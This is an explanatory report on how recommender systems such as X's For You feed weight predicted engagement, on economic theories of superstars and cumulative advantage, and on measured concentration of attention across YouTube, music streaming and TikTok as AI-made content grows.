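# Recommender objectives and the concentration of attention when AI makes most content

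## How a recommender chooses what people see

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in a feed, a playlist or a list of results. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops depend on one because each holds far more material than any person could look through. When someone opens a social media app, the recommender picks the few dozen posts they see out of many millions.

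An older and simpler kind of feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter gave it up in 2016, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop of platform staff and academics. Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for comparison, and those users spend less time on the service, which largely explains the switch.

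Platforms rarely publish how their ranking works. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. The code Twitter released in 2023 was a standard engagement-prediction design of the kind most major platforms use, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Researchers told Engadget that a January 2026 release was little help to anyone trying to understand how X works. In August 2026, X also published the numbers it uses to rank posts in For You, its default feed. The stages below follow that feed. Other platforms differ in the details, and outsiders mostly can't check by how much.

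### Gathering candidates and predicting responses

When a user opens the feed, the system first collects data on that user, mainly their recent likes, replies and shares and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. According to X (2026), a store named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts, while a model named Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix turns the user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's tastes, and turns each post into a list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to measure how well the post fits the user. The best-fitting posts become candidates.

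This step cuts millions of posts to a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code. A post that fails here never receives a score, though this step gets less attention than the scoring that follows. The system also drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts that are too old, and posts from muted accounts or with muted words.

A second Phoenix model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), then estimates how the user would respond to each remaining post. It makes about sixty predictions per post. These include the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, tap "not interested" or report it to the moderators, as well as quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. X's engineers removed the handwritten rules that once defined a relevant post, and the model instead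 learns relevance from what users engaged with before.

X's model scores each post against the user's history, independently of the other candidates. X can therefore store the scores and reuse them for three minutes if the user refreshes. However, ten near-identical posts can all score well, so any variety has to come from a later step.

### One score from many predictions

Sixty predictions don't put posts in order. For that the system needs a single number per post, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum:

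score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in a particular way, and each w is the weight on that response. The sum is the ranking objective, which the recommender is designed to maximize.

Suppose video A has a 0.6 chance that the user finishes it and a 0.2 chance that the user, if asked, would call it worth the time. For video B, the chances are 0.4 and 0.7. A recommender that ranks on finishing alone puts A first. If both responses carry a weight of 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so B goes first. With the weight on finishing held at 1, the order flips once the weight on "worth the time" passes 0.4, where both videos score 0.68. The people who set the weights can therefore change the order even when the videos, the user and the predictions stay the same.

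X has published its weights more recently than any other large platform. The August figures in the table come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), and, for replies between users who follow each other, from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the AI model Claude.

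| Predicted response | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
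| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August an ordinary reply or a quote carried 5, and a repost 1.

The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. After the August release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct it. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it, then with the December weights the like adds about 0.035 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

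The same confusion affects the positive weights. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) concluded from the figures that X's ranking aims mainly at shares. That may be true, but the weights can't establish it without the typical probability of each action. Few people copy links, and a weight of 20 on a rare action can add less to a post's score than a weight of 0.5 on a common one.

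Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so doubling every weight would change nothing. Between August and December, the penalty on "not interested" grew by 29 percent, but the weight on a like grew by 42 percent, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

### Who sets the weights

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a platform might "maximize" something. The highest level is company goals, such as daily active users or revenue. Next are the results that teams have to show over six to twelve months, followed by the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing. The lowest level is the weights inside the ranking formula. Companies have no agreed method for finding the weights that best serve their top-level goals.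 Experiments need so many users and so much time that a platform can try only a few combinations, and estimates from past data mix the effects of the ranking with unrelated differences between users.

The weights therefore rest partly on judgment, and they change. Mick lists the "not interested" weight at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each change made the weight exactly 10 percent larger in size, which looks more like a manual adjustment than an estimate from data. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the company was working on models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). By December the formula had a term for whether a user would finish a video of more than 30 seconds, but its weight was zero, so video A's strong point added nothing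 to its score.

Changing how a recommender weights its signals can change a platform's purpose. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks alone to ranking them by a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over time more users kept coming back.

### Rules on variety and safety

X adjusts the weighted sum in several steps before it orders the posts, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes in sequence. If the predicted bad responses to a post outweigh the good ones, the system compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. When an author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, which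 gives original posts by followed accounts an advantage over everything else. The last step gives up a little score for variety by holding back posts that resemble ones already chosen.

The system has little data on a new post from an unknown author, so it can also move one such post up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed and see how people respond. In August, authors needed fewer than 1,000 followers to qualify. By December, X had raised the limit to 50,000 and restricted the trial to viewers who read the post's language.

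X runs safety checks after it ranks posts. These checks can let a post through, put it behind a warning or remove it. Posts from accounts the user follows skip 26 of them. A spam filter that catches nearly all spam will also catch some legitimate posts, and X accepts that error more readily for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that removals at this stage leave no gaps.

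### Learning from what the user does

What the user does with those 35 posts is added to the history that shapes the next request and becomes training data for the models. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect.

The loop is weak because it produces evidence only about items the system has already shown. A post that never enters the candidate pool gets no likes, even if people would have enjoyed it. A small fraction of users and items also accounts for most engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so the models learn mostly from the busiest users and the most visible posts. The trial slot for new authors, which is one post per feed, partly remedies this.

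### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences from stated preferences, and the two often differ. A revealed preference is what others infer from a person's behavior, so a user who watches cooking videos to the end presumably likes cooking videos. A stated preference is what the person says they want in a survey, rating, setting or written instruction. In the two-video example, finishing is evidence of a revealed preference and "worth the time" is evidence of a stated one.

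X's table includes both kinds of signal. The company infers a user's taste from likes, clicks and shares. A tap on "not interested" is closer to an instruction, and Cunningham and colleagues class it as a user control, along with muting and blocking. But the score uses the model's prediction, based on past behavior, that the user would give that instruction. Platforms treat surveys in much the same way, asking a few users and predicting the answers of the rest.

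AI-made content is content that a generative model produced wholly or mostly. If a person did much of the work, "AI-assisted" is the better term. X's published scoring formula adds up predicted responses to a post, none of which concerns how the post was made. A generated video and a filmed one with the same predicted responses therefore get the same score, whatever each cost to make.

### Measuring concentration

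Top share is one measure of how unevenly attention is distributed. It is the fraction of all views, streams or sales that goes to the most popular items or producers. For example, if five videos receive 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 views, the top 20 percent of videos is the single most viewed one, and its share is 80 percent.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, reflects the whole distribution of views. It equals the sum of the gaps in views between every pair of items, divided by the number of items times the total number of views. The five videos make ten pairs, whose gaps add up to 326, so the coefficient is 326 / (5 × 100), or about 0.65. A value of 0 means every item gets the same number of views, and a value near 1 means almost all views go to very few items.

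Top share and the Gini coefficient can disagree because top share ignores how views are distributed below the cut-off. The top share is 80 percent whether views are split 80, 20, 0, 0 and 0 or 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5, but the Gini coefficient is 0.72 for the first split and 0.60 for the second.

The Gini coefficient and the top 20 percent's share of views can also mislead when the number of items grows, which matters when machines produce them in bulk. If 95 new videos that nobody watches are added to the original five, no video gains or loses a viewer. But the Gini coefficient rises from 0.65 to 0.98, and the top 20 percent of videos, now twenty instead of one, hold all the views instead of 80 percent. The most popular video's share stays at 80 percent. A rising coefficient may therefore mean that popular videos are taking viewers from the rest, or only that there are more unwatched videos.

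X's feed has 35 places however many posts compete for them, and users don't get more time when the supply of videos doubles. Generative models have removed most of the cost of making content, which used to limit supply. Which items get seen when a nearly unlimited supply competes for limited attention?

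## Why a few items take most of the attention

Hit songs, films and videos reach many times more people than average ones, and did long before recommender systems or generative AI. Economists call this the superstar effect, in which small differences in quality or luck lead to very large differences in audience and income. Researchers have three main explanations for it. Sherwin Rosen attributed it to differences in talent combined with cheap copying. Moshe Adler attributed it to people's wish to enjoy what others know, and sociologists to the tendency of popular things to become more popular. All three can account for past hits, but they lead to different predictions about a market in which making a new item costs almost nothing.

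### Small leads and cheap copies

The economist Rosen based his account in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) on two conditions. First, worse performers are a poor substitute for a better one. A listener values one great concert more than an evening of ten mediocre singers. Second, a single performance can serve an audience of any size at little extra cost.

In *Stardom and Talent*, Rosen's main critic, Adler (2005), uses singers to illustrate how the conditions work together. When all music was live, even the best singer could perform in only a limited number of halls, so lesser singers found audiences in the others. Recordings let every listener hear the best singer for about the price of hearing the tenth best, and few had a reason to choose the tenth. The best singer's audience grew by far more than the difference in talent would suggest, and income could grow with it.

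Income depends on price as well as audience, though. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot made this point in 1998 with an example that Adler retells for two artists and two identical listeners. Each listener would pay up to $1 for artist A's music and up to $2 for artist B's. Without recordings, each artist can serve only one listener, so A charges $1 and B charges $2. When copying becomes free, B can sell to both listeners. But A can cut the price to zero, which would leave a listener $1 better off, so B can charge no more than $1. B's two sales then bring in $2, the same as before.

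B now has the whole audience but earns no more money. B can charge each listener at most the difference in value between B and the next-best artist. A star with a small lead can therefore get rich only if the audience is large enough to make up for the low price. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, adds that superstar effects also occur in markets that don't meet Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings.

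Robert Frank and Philip Cook applied the idea well beyond the arts in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). In a winner-take-all market, a product that people prefer even slightly gets a disproportionate share of the revenue. Frank and Cook argued that the large prizes in such markets attract too many contestants, who give up ordinary jobs and sometimes their education for a small chance of winning. Rosen doubted that this mattered much, because he thought most people learn their odds quickly and quit.

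### Stars among equals

Adler proposed a different explanation in 1985. He argued that many artists have enough talent to be stars, but most never become stars because audiences want to enjoy the same art as other people. With music or film, he wrote, "the more you know, the more you enjoy." Economists call this knowledge "consumption capital." People build it by experiencing the work, talking about it with friends and reading about it. The last two are much easier when the artist is popular.

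A star can therefore emerge from a group of equals. Listeners at first pick new artists at random, and by chance one artist ends up with slightly more listeners than the rest. That artist's listeners find it easier to meet someone who knows the songs, and newspapers have more reason to write about the artist. Other listeners switch for the same reasons, which widens the lead. Because an early lead is valuable, some artists try to buy one. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their songs.

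An equally talented rival can't win this audience back, even with a lower price, because a discount doesn't make up for having nobody to talk to about her work. In a quick comparison, listeners also underrate the rival because they know the star's work well and hers hardly at all. People can remember only so many names, a related limit that Frank and Cook call "mental shelf space."

### The Music Lab experiment

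Cumulative advantage means that early popularity brings more exposure, which brings more popularity. It can happen even when people don't want to talk about music. People who face too many songs may take a high download count as a sign of quality, or try whatever is at the top of the list.

The idea is hard to test because nobody can replay history. The Harry Potter books may have succeeded because they were what readers wanted, but nobody can repeat their 1997 release to check. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

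The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. All worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads. The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and about 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a random order on a grid. The second time, visitors in the worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

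Seeing what others had chosen made success more unequal in every world. The follow-up paper by Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, gives the figures:

| | Random order | Most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of downloads across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance that a visitor listens to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
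| Chance that a visitor listens to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

In the independent group of the second run, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19. Every world with a sorted list was more unequal than every world without one. The second run changed both the layout and the order, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of position, but the combined effect was large.

A song's appeal still affected its success. The researchers measured appeal by a song's share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners couldn't see what others had downloaded. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The sorted list also made a song's success about 50 percent less predictable from one world to the next, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

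Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 participants, who were older and more international. The markets were about as unequal as before, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery," an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but with the older audience it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Between the two original runs, by contrast, the average ranking of the songs hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93), but inequality grew, with the typical Gini coefficient rising from about 0.34 to about 0.50. In these experiments, the audience's tastes influenced which songs did well, and the way the site displayed popularity influenced how far ahead the winners got.

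*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a further experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' true popularity figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the overall ranking did not stay reversed, partly because the best songs regained their popularity.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside the experiment, where marketing, critics and the media add to it. Recommenders also add to it, because many use collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar tastes have chosen. What a user sees next therefore depends partly on what is popular among those people. The media analyst Doug Shapiro lists this, along with word of mouth and reviews, among the ways popular items become more popular.

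Music Lab's songs were fixed in advance. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested how popularity affects the people who make things, using 1,008 participants who created small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed up to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. The aim was to make an image that later participants would pick. In half of the 128 separate markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 in those markets and 0.61 in the rest. Images in the markets with visible popularity were also less varied, and participants there were less likely to turn an image into something completely different. For most of the experiment, outside raters found these images less creative and less attractive, though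 the gap shrank and may have reversed near the end.

### How a small lead becomes a large share

A standard formula from the study of choice shows how much a small lead can be worth:

share of item i = exp(b × qᵢ) / [exp(b × q₁) + exp(b × q₂) + … + exp(b × qₙ)]

Here q is an item's quality, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sharpness of choice is b. At b = 0 people choose at random, and as b rises they choose the best item more reliably. Gautheron and colleagues used a formula of this kind to model participants who chose images on their merits.

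Suppose there are ten songs. Nine have a quality of 1.0 and one has a quality of 1.1.

| Sharpness b | Leader's share | Share of each other song |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 8.5% |
| 30 | 69.1% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 94.3% | 0.6% |

The songs are the same in every row. The leader gets exp(b × 0.1) times as much attention as any other song, which is 2.7 times when b is 10 and 148 times when b is 50.

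The sharpness of choice, b, can come from the listeners or from the system that ranks songs for them. Listeners who can barely hear differences in quality have a low b. But if a recommender ranks songs by an accurate prediction of quality and listeners play whichever comes first, the result is the same as if b were very high. In Music Lab, the most popular song was about three times as likely to get a listen as a middling one when the order was random, and about ten times as likely when the list was sorted by popularity. Sorting made listeners' choices depend more sharply on popularity, which only partly reflects quality.

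The other two explanations fit into the formula if q includes more than talent. In Adler's account, part of a song's value to a listener comes from how many other people know it. With cumulative advantage, q rises with each download. If ten songs start out equal, one of them will get a few extra downloads by luck, and a high b will magnify the lead those downloads give it.

### What cheap creation should change

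Generative AI cuts the cost of creating a work, whereas recording, broadcasting and the internet cut the cost of copying one. The consequences below are predictions from theory, and some of them conflict.

Frank and Cook's reasoning implies that people will make many more items as entry gets cheaper. Suppose the winner in a market earns $1 million and every entrant has the same chance of winning. If entering costs $1,000, it pays to enter until there are 1,000 entrants. If the cost falls to $1, it pays until there are a million. Fewer people would need to give up a career to take part, but each entry would have a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

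In Rosen's account, cheap copying gave stars larger markets. When creating content also becomes cheap, stars face closer rivals. In the earlier example, artist B could charge $1 because the next-best music was worth $1 less to each listener. If each listener values a free AI-made song at $1.90, B can charge no more than $0.10, and income from the two listeners falls from $2 to $0.20, even though B keeps both. A star's earnings could therefore collapse well before the audience leaves.

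On services where listeners don't pay per song, artists compete for attention instead of on price, and the choice formula gives an idea of what to expect. Take the ten songs with b at 50 and add 990 AI-made ones:

- If the new songs are as good as the nine ordinary ones, the leader's share falls from 94 percent to 13 percent.
- If they are all worse than the ordinary ones by 0.1, the leader keeps 90 percent.
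- If 989 of them match the ordinary ones and one is better than the old leader by 0.1, that song takes 95 percent and the old leader is left with 0.6 percent.

A large supply therefore spreads attention only if many of the new items come close to the best without beating it. The formula also treats all songs as equally different, so it probably understates the danger from imitation. If an exact imitation of the leader appears when b is 10, the formula predicts that both versions get 18.8 percent, partly by drawing listeners from the other nine songs. In practice the two would mostly split the leader's fans, leaving each with about 11.6 percent.

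Economists have only recently begun to build formal models of AI supply. According to *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024), earlier studies had not examined in detail how generative AI affects concentration and variety at the same time. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) include the harm done when cheap production pollutes the market with poor information, which the choice formula leaves out. Their model predicts that the market splits in two.

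Adler's account is more favorable to established stars. If an equally talented human can't win over a star's audience by charging less, an equally good AI-made song shouldn't be able to either, even if it's free. Its listeners would have nobody to discuss it with and no interviews to read. The essay *Infinitely Wide Culture*, by dallascard, makes a similar point about Taylor Swift, whose fans follow her whole story as well as her music. Glenn MacDonald argued in 1988 that audiences also pay more for performers with a good track record, because many newcomers turn out to be bad. But Adler's argument doesn't require a star to be human, so an AI-made singer that enough people were already talking about would have the same protection.

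Under cumulative advantage, an item's first few listeners decide whether it succeeds, and those listeners become scarce when content is easy to make. In the sorted run of Music Lab, each world's visitors listened to songs about 2,500 times, or roughly 50 times per song. If the site had offered 48,000 songs, the same visitors could have tried at most about 5 percent of them, and nobody would have found out how good the rest were. The later run with older participants gives this reasoning some support. They listened to 7.2 songs each in the two worlds, compared with 3.5 before, and success was more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that more listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. Adding songs without adding listeners should have the opposite effect, leaving more to luck or to whoever decides which new items are shown early. On X, one post by a smaller author gets an early showing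 through a trial slot in the feed.

The accounts differ most on what happens to existing stars. Rosen's account predicts that close AI-made substitutes will cut their earnings, and Adler's predicts that they won't as long as people keep talking about the same stars. Cumulative advantage protects stars only while they keep getting exposure. A recommender that ranks each new song on early responses could produce a string of short-lived hits by unknown or AI-made performers. If an unknown producer releases something clearly better than the current hits, it wins in Rosen's model but may never find an audience in the other two.

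Blind listening tests could help distinguish Rosen's explanation from Adler's. If listeners rated unfamiliar AI-made songs as highly as unfamiliar songs by a star, but kept playing the star's songs whenever they could see the artists' names, that would favor Adler's explanation.

### A different item for every person

These predictions all assume that many people choose from the same items, and generative AI could change that. In the blog post *The infinite tail* (2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin writes that the internet replaced a short list of hits with millions of existing titles, and that a chatbot can now invent a recipe for the one person who asked. Spotify's co-CEO Gustav Söderström has described a path "from access to personalization and now generation," according to PYMNTS's *AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One*.

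Rosen's own reasoning supports the best objection to the idea that a few items will keep most of the attention. Stars depend on copying being much cheaper than creating. If a song made for one listener costs as little as a copy of a hit, the hit loses its cost advantage, and the new song may suit that listener better. If a million listeners each choose a song made for them, they play a million different songs, and each song has one listener.

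Sarkar (2026), in *Filter Babel*, takes the idea to its extreme in a thought experiment. A woman named Maya watches series an AI system generates for her alone and loves a novelist no one else has heard of. One evening she declines a dinner invitation, partly because she has seen nothing the other guests would know. Sarkar calls this condition "the crowd of one." *AI as Entertainment* (2026) raises a milder version of the same worry, that tailored entertainment could leave a society with fewer stories in common.

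If people enjoy art more when they can share it, as Adler's theory suggests, Maya has a reason to watch what her friends are watching even if her private series is better. Adler remarks that there would be no common culture if everyone followed a different artist. But in Sarkar's story, Maya can discuss her series at any hour with Lira, an AI companion that remembers it and has opinions about the plot. If any knowledgeable partner will do, popular works lose the advantage Adler described. They keep it if people mainly want to talk to their friends and colleagues, because Lira can't help Maya join the conversation at dinner.

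There is already some evidence that attention is fragmenting. Quillette's *AI and the End of Common Culture* (2026) notes that 76 million people watched the finale of *Seinfeld* in 1998, while 18 million watched the top-rated finale of 2019, for *The Big Bang Theory*. But viewers in 2019 had left for other channels and services, where they still watched shows made for large audiences. The figures show that the biggest television events reach fewer people, which could be true even if a few titles took most of the viewing everywhere else. In Every's *Power Laws Have More Power Than You Think* (2023), Shapiro argues that the internet both fragments and concentrates attention. Personalized selection also leaves room for shared hits, since two people with different playlists can still have some songs in common.

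Even if people did switch to private items, they might still favor the same stars. For example, a million listeners could each ask for a new song in the style of the Beatles. Each song would have only one listener, but attention would still be concentrated on the Beatles.

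## How concentrated attention is, and what recommenders do to it

On YouTube and music streaming services, the most popular 1 percent of items get about 90 percent of the attention. Theories of superstars predict that attention will be concentrated, but not how much. The concentration is hard to measure because platforms rarely publish complete view counts and items that nobody watches or listens to are difficult to find.

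### Sampling YouTube at random

Most studies of YouTube find videos through keyword searches, lists of known channels or trails of recommendations, all of which turn up popular videos far more often than obscure ones. For example, *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) used a crawler, a program that collects pages by following links. Roughly 30 percent of its videos had 1,000 views or fewer, and the top 0.1 percent received about 27 percent of all views. In later random samples, about 85 percent of videos had 1,000 views or fewer, and the top 0.1 percent received more than half of all views. Changes to YouTube between the studies may explain some of the difference, but the crawler also almost certainly missed most of the barely watched videos. Its top 0.1 percent was the top of an already popular group, which made attention look more evenly spread than it was.

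In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by guessing video addresses at random. Each address ends in an 11-character code, with about 18.4 quintillion possible codes. The team's software kept the codes that led to a public video, so a video with no views was as likely to turn up as a hit. The software made an average of 1.87 billion wrong guesses for each of the 10,016 videos it found, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*.

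The success rate also gives an estimate of YouTube's size. If one code in 1.87 billion leads to a video, then 18.4 quintillion codes lead to about 9.9 billion videos, close to the team's estimate of 10 billion for the end of 2022. The team could check its methods in 2025, when YouTube announced on its twentieth anniversary that it had over 20 billion videos. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* that the team ran its scripts again the next day and estimated that there were 19.4 billion public videos.

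Just 16 videos had more than half of the views in the original random sample of YouTube videos, and almost 5 percent of the sampled videos had none, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). Each video had only about a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, so the sample almost certainly missed YouTube's biggest hits, and the true concentration is probably higher.

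*One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) is a larger study that used a faster method, which the team had tested against the guessed sample. Searching YouTube for the first few characters of a video's code returns up to 20 videos whose codes have a hyphen right after those characters. The researchers collected 246,381 videos this way between September 2023 and March 2024, and used speech recognition software to identify those in four languages.

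| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the sample | 33,772 | 10,446 | 17,142 | 7,031 |
| Median views | 38 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Mean views | 7,644 | 10,883 | 10,763 | 10,432 |
| Top 1 percent's share of views | 84.9% | 86.5% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| Top 0.1 percent's share of views | 54.1% | 53.7% | 78.6% | 58.7% |

The last row is the least reliable because the top 0.1 percent of the Russian sample is only seven videos. The figures for the top 1 percent are close to a newer estimate by the research firm Omdia that the top 1 percent of YouTube videos accounted for 91 percent of viewing time. Omdia put the total number of videos on YouTube at 29 billion in December 2025. IBC, a media industry publication, reported the 91 percent figure without explaining how Omdia reached it.

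Two facts make these numbers less dramatic. First, 1 percent of 29 billion videos is still 290 million videos. Second, many people who upload videos aren't looking for an audience. Zuckerman and McGrady's random videos included homework assignments, family birthdays and condo board meetings, and a recording of a meeting can be useful even if only the ten members who missed it watch. If researchers could leave such videos out, the top 1 percent's share would probably be lower.

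### Music and social posts

Luminate, a music data company, counts streams across the whole catalog rather than a sample. Its *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) covers 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion audio streams worldwide. Almost half the tracks had ten streams or fewer in 2025, and 88 percent had 1,000 or fewer. The catalog grew by 37.9 million tracks during the year, and 86 percent of that growth was in tracks with 100 streams or fewer.

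Luminate groups tracks into tiers by number of streams, which gives a range for the top tracks' share of all streams. About 2.9 million tracks, or 1.1 percent of the total, had at least 100,000 streams. They took at least 86 percent of all streams, which would be their share if every other track had reached the upper limit of its tier. Their share would be about 97 percent if every other track had been at the bottom of its tier.

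Much of this listening goes to songs that are well short of global hits. The 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams accounted for 49.4 percent of the total. By the same reasoning, the roughly 12,300 tracks with more than 50 million streams accounted for between 19 and 40 percent.

There is less evidence on top shares for social posts. Steel, Ruths and colleagues worked out how TikTok generates post IDs and used this to collect nearly every post still available from one hour on April 10, 2024 (*Just Another Hour on TikTok*, 2025). Users had made about 12 million posts in that hour, of which 5.2 million remained accessible. The accessible posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100, and more than half had no comments. Attention was clearly uneven, but these figures don't give a top share. Attention appears to be even more concentrated on X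 than on YouTube. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy reached this conclusion in 2025 by comparing X with the random YouTube samples, according to *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026).

Viewing is less concentrated among services than among videos on YouTube. YouTube took 13.8 percent of US television viewing time in June 2026, the largest share of any media company, according to Nielsen figures in Elite Content Marketer's *53 YouTube Statistics Marketers Need to Know in 2026*. That figure covers only television sets, so it leaves out the many short videos people watch on phones.

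### Wider choices in a narrower market

Recommendations drive almost three-quarters of YouTube's traffic, according to Zuckerman and McGrady. YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, although only about 4 percent of its videos have that many, according to *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023). These figures don't prove that the recommender makes attention more concentrated, because without it viewers might rely on charts and concentrate their views on even fewer videos.

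In the 2000s, many people expected the internet to shift demand from hits to niche items, the "long tail" of the sales curve. Online shops can stock far more than physical ones, and search tools help buyers find niche items. Data from Netflix's film rental business only partly supported this idea. Tan and Netessine (2013) found that demand for a fixed number of titles at either end of the popularity ranking, such as the top ten or the bottom ten, had fallen over time. Meanwhile, the number of different films that people rented had grown greatly, so ten titles made up an ever smaller part of the selection.

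Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar argued in "Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall" (2009) that recommenders could strengthen hits. In a simple version of their model, shoppers arrive one at a time and choose between two products. A shopper follows the system's recommendation with probability r. Otherwise the shopper follows their own taste and picks product A with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far. In the long run, product A's share of sales settles at one of two values:

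- (1 − r)p + r, if A gets ahead
- (1 − r)p, if A falls behind

Suppose shoppers like two products, A and B, equally (p = 0.5) and a fifth of them follow the recommendation (r = 0.2). Early luck decides which product ends up with 60 percent of sales and which with 40 percent. If 60 percent of shoppers prefer A and a quarter follow the recommendation, A ends up with either 70 or 45 percent of sales, so the product fewer people prefer can outsell the other.

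Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated markets with many products, where the recommender suggests what similar shoppers have bought. In these markets, each person can buy a wider range of products even as total sales become more concentrated. Suppose four listeners each play a different song, so each song has 25 percent of the plays. A recommender then introduces all four to the same hit, which they play as often as their old favorite. Each listener now hears two songs, but the hit has 50 percent of all plays and the other songs have 12.5 percent each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squared shares, rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

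*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses the name "diversity paradox" for this pattern and notes that the empirical findings on diversity often conflict.

### What experiments on platforms found

David Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a 2020 experiment with podcasts on Spotify. They randomly assigned users to get either podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to or podcasts that were popular with people in the same demographic group. Personalization increased podcast streams by about 29 percent. It made each user's podcast listening about 12 percent less diverse, but listening across all users about 6 percent more diverse. For instance, a sports fan might have heard more sports podcasts and a comedy fan more comedy, instead of both hearing the same few shows from a shared list.

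In the largest recent experiment, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*) followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during that time. None of these improvements was designed to promote titles of a particular popularity. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

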